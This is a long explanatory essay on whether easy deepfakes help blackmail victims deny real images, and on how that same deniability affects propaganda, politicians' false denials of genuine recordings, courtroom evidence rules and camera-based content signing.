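Sextortion can cause severe distress. Thorn's *The state of sextortion in 2025* (2025) reports that one in seven victims in its 2024 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 harmed themselves as a result. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have died by suicide after sextortion for money. Many victims may not have thought of denying the material, or may not have expected anyone to believe them, so these cases don't show that deniability is useless.

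The surveys can't separate the effects of real and fake images. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) counts threats involving images of the victim together with those involving images "people might believe are of them". The FBI and NCMEC totals don't count people who escaped by saying that an image was fake. Someone who ignored a threat and heard nothing more may never have reported it, so successful denials are probably missing from the data. A better test would take victims who received similar demands, some over genuine images and others over fakes, and compare whether they paid and whom they expected to believe them.

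Many blackmailers also want something other than money. In *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, its summary of the same survey, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that 59.5% of girls faced demands for more intimate material, compared with 18.3% of boys. Financial demands were more common among boys (79.3%) than girls (33.6%). If a victim gives in to a threat based on a fake and sends a real image, the blackmailer no longer needs the fake, so a later fall in the value of fakes would not help that victim.

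### Officials and teenagers

The argument is stronger for public officials. Compromising material about public figures, often called by the Russian word *kompromat*, works largely by persuading people who have never met the target. Suppose an official would lose $1 million if everyone believed a video, plus $20,000 whether or not anyone believed it. At the same levels of belief as before, easily made fakes reduce the expected loss from about $937,000 to $202,000, a fall of 78%. For someone who would lose $5,000 through belief and $20,000 through humiliation, it falls by only 15%. Teenagers are often closer to the second case, though money is a poor measure of what they have to lose.

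Officials can get help from press offices, lawyers and security staff. The public has already seen many deepfakes of politicians, so it may accept their denials more readily than a private person's.

But a state can vouch for its own material. In 1999, the office of Russia's prosecutor general, Yury Skuratov, was investigating corruption around the Kremlin when Kremlin officials showed him a video of a man who looked like him in bed with two women. He wrote a resignation letter but later fought to stay, and state television broadcast the video. Skuratov denied being the man in it. Vladimir Putin, then head of the security service, said publicly that an expert examination had found it genuine, and Skuratov eventually lost his post. Today he could plausibly blame a deepfake, but a security service could still claim to have authenticated the video, or release bank records and witness statements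 to support it.

In 2021 the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, warned that foreign powers could use deepfakes to blackmail officials or people with access to classified information. The strength of such a threat depends partly on how the official's employer would react. If the employer withdraws security clearances on suspicion alone, an innocent official has a reason to hide the threat, and hiding it gives the blackmailer a real secret to use. If the employer treats fakes as routine and doesn't punish people for reporting them, both innocent and guilty officials can come forward more safely. But guilty officials can also try to escape the consequences of genuine evidence by claiming it is fake.

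Teenagers facing mass extortion have less to gain from public doubt. Blackmailers threaten to send the images to friends and family, whose reactions may hurt even if they suspect a fake. According to NCMEC, many cases begin when someone using a fake account persuades a boy to send a real image, so the blackmailer may also have the conversation in which he sent it. Saying "it's AI" might still help him, particularly if it makes telling a parent easier.

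Removing the images helps whether or not they are genuine. NCMEC runs a free service that computes hashes of sexual images of people under 18 and gives the hashes to participating platforms, which can use them to find and delete copies. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 requests covering over 273,000 images and videos. Platforms join voluntarily, so copies can still circulate elsewhere, including on encrypted apps that give NCMEC little or no information.

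## Would deniable evidence weaken propaganda?

Blackmailers need to frighten one victim, whereas propagandists have to change what a large audience thinks or does. The video of the man who looked like Skuratov served both purposes.

The case for deniability is that forged or selectively leaked recordings persuade because people treat a recording as proof. Once everyone knows that anyone can fake one, people should discount recordings from unknown sources and rely more on newspapers and broadcasters that would lose their audience if caught passing on fakes. Forgers would then gain little, and people who steal genuine material would gain less because they couldn't easily prove it is genuine.

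The argument is most convincing for hacked emails. If Google had already published its old signing keys in 2016, WikiLeaks couldn't have used DKIM to authenticate John Podesta's messages, and careful newspapers would have had to corroborate each email. That takes time, which matters when a leak comes a few weeks before an election. A reporter who has to ask the people involved about an email may also learn what the leaker left out.

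### How much a video tells you

The theory behind the first step comes from the philosopher Don Fallis, who argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes make videos in general carry less information. Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical debate, *Deepfakes*, explains Fallis's measure, which is essentially the likelihood ratio used for Ben's video. The closer fakes bring that ratio to 1, the less information a video carries.

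Fallis compares videos to coral snakes, whose coloured bands warn that they are venomous. Harmless king snakes mimic the bands, and the more of them there are, the less information the bands carry, even on a real coral snake. Genuine videos likewise carry less information as fakes become more common, so people end up with fewer true beliefs and perhaps fewer false ones.

Doubt is much more useful if people learn which clips to doubt than if they doubt all clips equally. Suppose an audience sees 1,000 political clips, of which 900 are genuine and 100 are fake, and believes 80% of each kind. After many warnings about deepfakes, it believes only 50% of each kind. It now believes 30 fewer fakes, but also 270 fewer genuine clips.

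Deepfakes might also become less effective as they become more common. Cavedon-Taylor describes an argument by Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga that compares them to harmless snakes with warning colours. If these snakes became too common, predators would ignore the colours and the snakes would lose their protection. People could similarly learn to ignore deepfakes if they saw enough of them. On this view, the best defence might be to let deepfakes spread until nobody takes them seriously.

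Cavedon-Taylor doubts this, pointing out that internet trolling became normal without becoming harmless. It grew to include publishing people's private details and sending armed police to their homes with false reports. The snake argument has another problem. If forgers gave up, people would start trusting videos again, which would make forgery worthwhile again. The number of fakes should therefore settle at the point where one more is barely worth making. Since making one now costs almost nothing, that number could be high.

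### Recordings as a check on liars

Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that losing trust in recordings would make people's spoken and written claims less reliable too. She calls recordings an "epistemic backstop", meaning something people can fall back on when they disagree about what happened.

Recordings do this in two ways. They expose particular lies. In 1974, a tape showed that Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere in the Watergate investigation, and he resigned within weeks. They also discourage people from lying, because anyone speaking about a public event knows that a recording might turn up. In 2017, Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, but then admitted he had none. Rini thinks the episode strengthened Comey's account, because Comey knew that tapes might exist and so had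 a strong reason to tell the truth.

She expects a series of "backstop crises", in which the public argues over whether an important recording is real and divides along party lines. Eventually a recording would count for no more than the word of the person who supplied it. A politician could then lie with less fear of being caught on tape. If she is right, deniability would weaken propaganda that uses forged recordings but help propaganda that consists of ordinary lies.

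This is a serious objection, although Rini describes her predictions as speculative. She suspects that people have lied less since recording became widespread, but offers no measurement. She also accepts that people have known for decades that photographs can be altered, and have not lost all trust in one another's word. She replies that people have so far been able to use video to settle doubts about photographs, but have nothing similar to settle doubts about video.

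### The people behind the camera

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) disputes the idea that recordings ever provided a check that didn't depend on other people. Fakes were common in early photography, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'". In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert combined posed actors, real faces and street scenes into pictures of atrocities by the revolutionary Paris Commune, then sold them as genuine. Film-makers used toy boats to show naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898.

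News photographs became more reliable largely because journalists made faking them a professional disgrace. Habgood-Coote concludes that people who trust a news photograph are relying on a whole profession to enforce its rules. Deepfakes are one more way of breaking those rules, so they make recordings somewhat less reliable but not worthless. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, likewise favours institutional backstops over digital ones.

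Habgood-Coote's description of most deepfakes as clumsy is out of date. He cited a 2022 video in which the head of Ukraine's president sat off-centre on his neck, but in 2026 Shykula and colleagues' volunteers failed to spot nearly half of the synthetic clips they saw. His historical argument still stands, because Appert's pictures also looked real to many people.

That history supports the hope that accountable sources can keep pictures trustworthy when anyone can fake them. It gives less support to the idea that public doubt is enough. A New York newspaper warned in 1869 that photographs could be faked, but American news photographers took decades to establish firm rules against faking. Those rules don't bind anonymous accounts.

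Accountable sources also can't help readers who distrust them. Tech Policy Press's *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* makes this point about systems for proving where a file came from. Someone who trusts only a political party's television channel may respond to deepfakes by relying on that channel even more.

### What people do when they know about fakes

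Knowing about deepfakes doesn't necessarily make people sceptical. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey, found that more than 90% of respondents worried that deepfakes would increase distrust of information and manipulate public opinion. Most weren't confident that they could spot one, but most still trusted the video and audio they found online. Other people may be too quick to trust a clip that looks real because they expect to notice a fake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, cites a study in which people overestimated their ability to tell deepfakes from real videos.

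In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. Some saw the full version, which reveals that an actor supplied the voice, and others saw one of two short clips without the explanation. About 16% of all participants believed that Obama had said it, but about a third were unsure. More people were unsure after seeing the short clips (35.1% and 36.9%) than after seeing the full version (27.5%).

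Participants who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. This fits the prediction that people will discount unsupported video, but Vaccari and Chadwick randomized only which video each participant saw, so people who already distrusted the news may have been more likely to feel unsure. The experiment also didn't test whether people turned to better sources.

Video may not be especially persuasive. In a study reported by Nieman Lab, Barari, Lucas and Munger presented about 5,750 Americans with invented political scandals as deepfake videos, audio recordings or text. Nearly half believed the videos, but they were no more convincing than the same stories in the other formats. If a written claim works as well as a fake recording, teaching people to distrust recordings removes only one of the propagandist's options. When participants sorted real clips from fake ones, party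 loyalty made a large difference to their accuracy on the real clips but not on the deepfakes. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also argues that technical quality isn't necessarily what makes a fake believable.

#### Sharper judgement or general distrust?

Warnings have mostly produced general distrust. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow warned people about political deepfakes in two experiments. The warnings didn't help participants spot fakes, but did make them more likely to think that real videos were fake. Hoes and colleagues (2024) found a milder version of this problem in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States,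 Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones.

Even warning people that a specific video is fake may not remove its influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants who were warned beforehand that the video was fake still relied on the confession when judging the person. Some may not have believed the warning.

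These experiments used brief warnings, but the deniability argument is about what people learn over years of living with fakes. Müller and Choong's listening game gives better evidence of this long-term learning. Compared with 2021, players had become more suspicious of real speech without getting better at rejecting fakes, although changes in the recordings may explain part of this.

### Propaganda that doesn't need proof

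Much political use of AI doesn't try to fool anyone. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, political consultants and Indian content creators, about how people used AI around the 2024 elections. It sorts portrayals of candidates into four kinds:

| | Obviously AI | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattering** | The Indian prime minister's face on a dancing rapper | A speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's approval |
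| **Hostile** | Two opposition leaders placed in a Bollywood scene about failure | A speech altered to include controversial statements |

Interviewees had expected mostly hidden, hostile fakes, but saw relatively few. Such fakes are the only kind in the table that works by offering false proof against a candidate. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian consultant, made his pictures cartoonish so that people would know AI had made them. He said that viewers who understood the message "do not care whether the image is real". Telling these viewers that anyone can fake a picture wouldn't change much.

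In Taiwan, the bigger concern was propagandists drowning out other people. AI can reword one message hundreds of times, so that the posts look like the independent opinions of many people. *Generative Propaganda* calls this "AIPasta", after the older practice of copying and pasting the same text. A burst of such posts appeared after a mistranslated government alert reported a satellite as a missile. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, compared the tactic to a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers send a website so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. In an experiment cited in the study, people were more likely to think that posts reflected a real consensus when they were reworded than when they were identical. Distrust of recordings doesn't protect anyone from these posts, because they offer only opinions. Proof that each account belongs to a different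 person would help more.

Repetition can also make a claim more believable without evidence. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news*, found that people rated a false headline as more accurate if they had seen it before, even when it was labelled as disputed by fact-checkers.

Ridicule also works on people who don't believe it. Rini quotes a 2018 post on the forum that gave deepfakes their name, in which a user asked for a fake gay sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya. The user predicted that "everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done". Nobody appears to have made the video, so the prediction is untested, but it relies on the same effect as the Lyndon Johnson legend.

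#### When doubt is the goal

Some propagandists want people to doubt everything. Rini describes how authoritarian governments flood the public with conflicting stories, without needing anyone to believe a particular one. People eventually stop trying to work out what is true and believe whatever suits them. Governments can do this more easily when people have already learned to dismiss every recording.

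Doubt can also be dangerous when nobody has faked anything. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents claimed that the video was a deepfake and that he was dead. It was probably genuine, but according to Rini, the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

Readers who respond to uncertainty by checking a careful newspaper are therefore harder to manipulate, but those who trust nobody may be easier to manipulate. The experiments measured more of this general distrust, partly because few gave participants a reputable source to check.

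### What happened in elections

Deceptive deepfakes have had little measurable effect on elections so far. *Deepfakes and Democracy*, a 2025 philosophy paper, cites a review of attempts to use them in several countries during 2023, which concluded that they made little difference to the results. An effect of one or two percentage points would be hard to detect but could decide a close race, so the attempts may still have done harm.

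Fakes are most likely to work when nobody has time to check them. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Slovakia restricts election coverage just before voting, which made the recording harder to rebut. His party came second, but nobody has shown that the recording decided the result. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a faked news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She denounced it, news organisations reported that it was fake, and she won with about 63% of the vote.

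The Irish fake was easy to disprove because Connolly could say that she was still running. A recording of a private conversation is harder to rebut, so public willingness to doubt recordings would have helped Šimečka more than Connolly.

*Generative Propaganda* attributes the shortage of hostile deepfakes mostly to social limits. Indian creators feared arrest, defamation claims and losing clients. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm, said that people in his small industry would stop giving him work if they caught him doing something shady. Context also protected audiences by helping them recognise fakes. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, knew that a video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party was fake because a real endorsement would have been reported around the world.

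These limits are much less effective against foreign governments and anonymous accounts, which can delete their posts and start again under another name. The study also relied mainly on experts and insiders, and its interviews with creators were all in India, so it can't show how ordinary voters reacted.

*Deepfakes and Democracy* offers a gloomier explanation for the lack of effect. Voters already hear so much spin and lying that they are sceptical of political information, so one more dubious video changes little. The paper argues that if reforms made politicians more honest, voters would probably become more trusting, and a deepfake would then do more damage. That risk would be a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, against making politics more truthful.

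The paper presents this only as a possibility, and it depends on voters extending their new trust to videos from strangers. They might not, because people can trust an honest minister and still ignore an anonymous clip, just as they can trust their bank and still hang up on a caller who claims to work there. The paper considers the objection that honest politicians would help to expose fakes, and replies that honesty wouldn't oblige them to correct false beliefs about their rivals. But a politician with a record of telling the truth could still deny a fake about themselves, and would be more likely to be believed.

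## Can wrongdoers escape genuine evidence by calling it fake?

Dishonest politicians can deny genuine recordings in the same words that honest ones use to deny fakes. Once people know that anyone can fake a recording, they more readily believe such false denials, an advantage for liars that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. Liberty Nation, a conservative news site, quotes a warning that if truth becomes a matter of opinion, power will flow to the people whose opinions are most prominent, including the authorities.

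Deniability can also protect wrongdoers from genuine evidence. In the example of Ben and the blackmailer, cheap fakes cut people's belief in the affair from 92% to 18%. The calculation would have been the same if the video had shown Ben taking a bribe or beating a prisoner, so viewers can't limit their doubts to videos that expose purely private matters.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability a voter assigns to an unsigned recording being fake after it has passed a platform's deepfake detector. Suppose voters think that 100 of every 1,000 such recordings are fake before screening. If the detector catches half the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine recordings, 50 fakes and 810 genuine recordings get through, so the dividend is 50/860, or about 6%. If voters think that 500 of the 1,000 are fake, the dividend rises to 250/700,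 or about 36%, with the same detector. Politicians can therefore make their own denials more believable by exaggerating how common fakes are.

### Two kinds of denial

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the tactic of calling genuine evidence fake in five survey experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office. Participants read about the scandal in text, except in two experiments where some watched the video instead. They then saw either no response from the politician or one the researchers had written.

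One kind of false denial appealed to uncertainty about what is real. The researchers based it on remarks such as Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's response to an Amnesty International report, "You can forge anything these days." The other kind, which they call oppositional rallying, blamed political enemies and encouraged supporters to unite. It was based partly on the response of Jim Fouts, an American mayor who accused his opponents of releasing "phony tapes" of him, although experts had confirmed the recordings were authentic.

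Participants rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much each denial raised the combined score compared with silence, in the two experiments that used both text and video. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Political psychologists consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
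|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Oppositional rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of participants who read about the scandal opposed a politician who stayed silent, but only 32–34% opposed one who called the story fake. The denials also worked on supporters of the other party. Across the experiments, rallying raised support by 0.28 among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among their opponents.

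The denials had a less clear effect on what people believed. Most of the experiments found no reliable change, perhaps because the questions were ambiguous. The last one asked directly whether the politician had really made the remark, and belief fell from 44% to 36% with the uncertainty denial and to 35% with rallying. Some participants may simply have liked a politician who fought back, an effect that a calculation based only on belief would leave out.

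Calling the story fake also raised support by 0.10 more than apologising did. Its advantage over a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation was only 0.06, which could easily be chance. Politicians have always been able to say "I never said that", so the experiments don't show that fakes have made lying more effective, though Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials might also work better now than they once did. In another experiment, they found that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

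### Is video still harder to deny?

The weak effect on video was reassuring, but it may not have lasted. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and the rallying denial began to work. The second experiment also used a different recruitment company and took place just after the 2022 elections, when party loyalty may have been stronger.

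Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger effect. In early 2024 they showed a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words in a speech. Participants were asked to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, and then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 for those who read the apology. They were also more likely to think someone had manipulated the video.

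But an apology confirms the accusation, so part of the gap may arise because confessing hurt the politician. For comparison, the study would have needed a politician who stayed silent, and it did not include one. Belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The choice of clips may matter too. Grohmann and colleagues note that participants in the earlier American experiments found half the videos somewhat familiar, which could have made them harder to deny, so they used politicians whom Germans were unlikely to know.

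A false denial can therefore work better than a confession against video evidence, but it is still unknown whether it reliably works better than silence. Both teams collected their data before the release of the generators in Shykula and colleagues' 2026 test, and nobody appears to have published a new comparison with silence since.

People also use what they know about the speakers to judge whether a recording is real. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to a tweet from the war in Sudan, in which a man named Ardol dismissed an authentic recording as AI-generated. He argued that samples of the speakers' voices were public and that anyone could now imitate even a dead person. Only 1.9% of commenters accepted this. Most of those who rejected it thought AI couldn't produce the inside jokes and local jargon in the recording. That was a reasonable clue at the time, but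 it is less reliable now that language models can learn a group's jokes and slang from its posts.

### How real denials fell apart

In the best-documented cases, another person or record contradicted the denial. These cases are probably not typical, because when a false denial succeeds completely, everyone remembers the recording as a fake.

One long dispute concerned a photograph of Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former British prince, with his arm around Virginia Giuffre's waist. She said Jeffrey Epstein's circle had trafficked her and that she was forced to have sex with the prince when she was 17. He has denied all her accusations and settled her lawsuit in 2022 without admitting wrongdoing. In a 2019 BBC interview, he said he didn't remember the photograph and that "Nobody can prove whether or not that photograph has been doctored." Ghislaine Maxwell, Epstein's accomplice, who also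 appears in the photograph, said in 2023 that there had never been an original.

*Email appears to confirm photo of former Prince Andrew and Virginia Giuffre*, a CNN report by Regan, describes an email that the US Justice Department released in 2026. Someone using the name "G Maxwell" had sent it to Epstein in January 2015 as a draft statement. It described a woman, evidently Giuffre, meeting Prince Andrew in London and having a photograph taken. Epstein had written something similar in 2011. Giuffre said she had shown the original print in 2011 to a reporter and a photographer, who took pictures of it.

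Giuffre said the picture came from a disposable film camera, so there was no digital signature to check. If Maxwell did write the email, it is strong evidence that the picture is real, because she was preparing her own defence and had no reason to invent an awkward photograph. It doesn't establish what else happened that day, and it only became public more than six years after the BBC interview.

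In early 2026, the Nigerian senator Adams Oshiomole claimed that a video showing him massaging a woman's feet on a private jet was AI-generated. DUBAWA's fact-check, *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated* (2026), rated his claim false. One detection tool found no sign of AI, and another was inconclusive. The fact-checkers also cited consistent lighting and the lack of blurred fingers, but good fakes now get these details right too. The most useful evidence came from Leshaan Da Gama, the influencer whose account had posted the video. According to news reports, she wrote on Instagram that it "wasn't AI". She could have had her own reasons to say so, but to keep blaming an unknown forger, the senator would have had to explain why she had contradicted him.

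In 2025, a video appeared to show Brigitte Macron pushing her husband, President Emmanuel Macron of France. A French journalist told RTÉ that a senior adviser had suggested to reporters that the video might be AI-generated. The Associated Press then published the full recording, and the president's office admitted that it was genuine. The denial failed quickly because the news agency had the complete video and a reputation to protect.

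Vaguer denials are harder to disprove. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that after riots in France in October 2026, Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated imagery but didn't say which pictures he meant. Some of the pictures may well have been fake, but a fact-checker can't test a claim about unidentified pictures, and viewers may apply it to whichever ones they dislike.

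Strangers may dismiss a genuine recording as fake even if nobody in it denies it. In January 2026, after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a genuine video surfaced of an earlier encounter between him and federal officers. Many people replying online insisted it was AI-generated, according to Poynter (2026).

### What courts require

Courts can do more than the public to test a denial. They can order people to hand over phones and server logs, and lawyers can question witnesses under oath. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, someone offering a recording needs only enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim. Testimony from someone who was there usually meets this standard. The other side can then challenge the recording, and the jury decides whether to believe it.

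Simply calling evidence a deepfake rarely works. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who was accused of taking a handgun to the 2021 Capitol riot, suggested that evidence against him might be AI-generated, but the jury convicted him. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* (2026) concludes from a survey of judges that an unsupported objection will fail in most federal courtrooms. Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that the council's guidance advises judges not to accept a deepfake claim just because the technology exists, but not to dismiss it out of hand either. It cites an Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, in which the court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

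*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a survey in which only 15 of 931 federal judges had seen a litigant challenge a recording as a deepfake. The survey didn't cover state courts, and its count can't include fakes that nobody questioned. One judge's answer revealed a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to a person's indictment. Prosecutors later had the charges dismissed, and the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI.

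#### The proposed federal rules

The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has been considering two changes. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, as *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* explains. It is mainly about whether a machine's conclusions are reliable. Draft Rule 901(c) deals with deepfakes, in two steps:

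1. The party who says that AI fabricated an item must present enough evidence to support that finding.
2. If they do, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The first step protects genuine evidence from empty denials, and the second makes it harder to get a fake admitted. The law professor Rebecca Delfino had proposed going further by having judges, instead of juries, decide whether evidence is authentic. She told Law360 that the committee dismissed that idea "out of hand" (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*).

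As of December 2026, neither rule appears close to taking effect. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action on Rule 707 for now and planned to study deepfakes further, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). Its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) shows that the committee had drafted Rule 901(c) but not approved it. Rule 901(c) was still a working draft in October, when the committee held a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The committee had earlier kept 901(c) in reserve so that it could act quickly if problems arose, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*.

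#### Is cross-examination enough?

In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) argue that courts need at most small procedural changes. Even if fakes cost nothing and no expert could tell them from real recordings, they argue, recordings would be no harder to handle than spoken testimony, which people have always been able to invent. Courts deal with lying witnesses by letting each side probe the other's evidence and by looking at the surrounding facts. For a recording, those facts include who made it, who has had it since and whether it fits the other evidence. The three scholars expect jurors to get better at this as they stop trusting recordings automatically.

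Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-generated (Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). Participants did slightly worse than chance. They tended to accept fake images and audio but reject genuine video and text. Legal training didn't help, and people were most confident about the type of media they judged worst.

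Classifying 28 items is different from hearing a trial. *Deepest Fakes* already assumes that nobody can spot a fake by looking, so the low scores don't refute it. The misplaced confidence is a bigger problem, because jurors who overestimate their ability to spot fakes may pay too little attention to where a recording came from. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier think the committee's drafts only partly solve the problem. They propose that the party offering digital evidence should have to prove it authentic whenever the other side gives a specific reason to suspect AI, and that courts should routinely consider technical tests, expert help and the file's history.

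The Texas case shows another limit of *Deepest Fakes*' argument. A grand jury, which decides whether to indict someone, normally hears only the prosecution's side. Cross-examination may eventually expose a fake, but by then the accused may have faced charges for months.

Stricter rules can also hurt people with genuine evidence. Suppose Carla records her husband threatening her, sends the clip to her sister through a messaging app and then loses her phone. The app has compressed the video and removed its metadata. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, has proposed a list of facts that could support a deepfake challenge, including missing metadata, unexplained compression artefacts and the absence of the original file.

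If the judge thinks these defects are enough, Carla must show that the video is more likely than not genuine. Her testimony alone may not prove this because, according to the draft's explanatory note, a good fake can fool even someone who was there. A sensible judge might decide that the defects are too common to prove anything, and her sister could testify about when the clip arrived. But her husband would have more grounds to challenge the video than under the present rule.

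### Footage from people who can't come forward

Carla can at least testify, but someone who films soldiers shooting civilians may need to stay anonymous and may have only an old phone that can't sign recordings. The accused may also run the police and the state broadcaster.

Officials can discredit genuine images without examining them. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. A few old or false pictures nearly always circulate during a crisis, and pointing to them can make people doubt the genuine ones.

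A timestamped hash can help defend a genuine video against claims that it is fake, without identifying the person who filmed it. A Poynter article by Adam Rose of Starling Lab reports that human rights investigators have started testing such methods on evidence of war crimes. Rose warns that fuller provenance data can be riskier, because revealing a phone's serial number could endanger a whistleblower.

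Suppose a man films a shell hitting a school at noon, and a contact abroad timestamps the file's hash within the hour. The next day, a satellite picture shows a hole in the roof exactly where the video shows it. A forger could have made a convincing video in that hour, but would have needed to know where the shell had landed. The timestamp is useful because it predates the public evidence that confirms the video. This works only if the man can get online in time and somebody keeps the original file.

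Investigators can also compare the video with recordings from other people, or match its buildings and shadows to a map and a time of day. If several strangers filmed the same attack from different streets, a forger would have to make all their recordings agree. But the view that lets an investigator confirm the location may also show the army which window the man was filming from, so a newspaper that vouches for him might have to crop out that view before publishing the video.

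Wider use of signing could make his position worse, as Gillmor and Stanley feared. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that once most genuine recordings are signed, the liar's dividend will fall to zero for signed recordings and rise for unsigned ones, which it calls "a price on not signing". Zero is too optimistic, because an army could say that a signed video shows actors or that an enemy stole the key. The rise for unsigned recordings is more plausible, and it would hurt the man at the window because he can't safely sign.

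## Can signing and deniability work together?

Signing makes recordings harder to disown, but the argument about blackmail depends on people being able to disown them easily. Ben, the blackmail victim, needs strangers to doubt an unsigned video, but the same doubt would hurt the man filming soldiers from his window, who needs strangers to believe his.

The usual way to reconcile signing with deniability is to let people choose what they sign. A minister signs a speech, a newspaper signs its photographs, and everyone leaves private messages and pictures unsigned. Email providers already remove that choice by signing private messages without asking the sender. Some phones now do much the same with photographs.

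### What phones sign

By default, the camera app on Google's Pixel 10 signs every JPEG photograph it takes by attaching Content Credentials (Lynch and Hanna, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, 2025). The announcement mentions no setting to turn this off. The owner can delete the credentials later, and Android Authority's *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (2025) describes a one-line command that does so while leaving the date and camera model in place. But the owner would have to do this for every copy of every private picture before a thief gained access to them.

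The certificate doesn't identify the owner. The phone uses a new key for each picture, so nobody can link two pictures by their keys. Google checks that each certificate request comes from a genuine phone but doesn't ask for a user account, and its policy is not to log internet addresses. Someone who looks up the credentials sees "Info by Google LLC".

This protects the person who took the picture, but a blackmail victim is often the person in it. Suppose Ben's former partner took intimate pictures of him with a Pixel 10. The credentials are evidence that a camera took the pictures, and his face identifies him. The partner can send them to Ben's employer without the certificate revealing who took them.

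In the earlier example, easily made fakes cut belief in Ben's affair from 92% to 18%. If signed fakes are as rare as convincing fakes used to be, a signed picture brings it back to 92%. Ben can still say that someone photographed a screen or tampered with a phone, as Buchanan did, but fewer people could have done that. The Pixel's timestamps also keep the credentials valid after the certificate expires.

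Many websites remove credentials from uploaded pictures, but a thief who copies files from a phone gets the originals, with any credentials intact. Sharing through Google Photos also keeps the credentials, according to Google's help page, and edits made there add to them. Credentials are therefore more likely to survive theft than publication on social media.

Apple leaves more to the user, since reference images are optional. Owners can share a picture with its reference signature, according to 9to5Mac's *iPhone 18 Pro can authenticate that your photo wasn’t edited with AI*.

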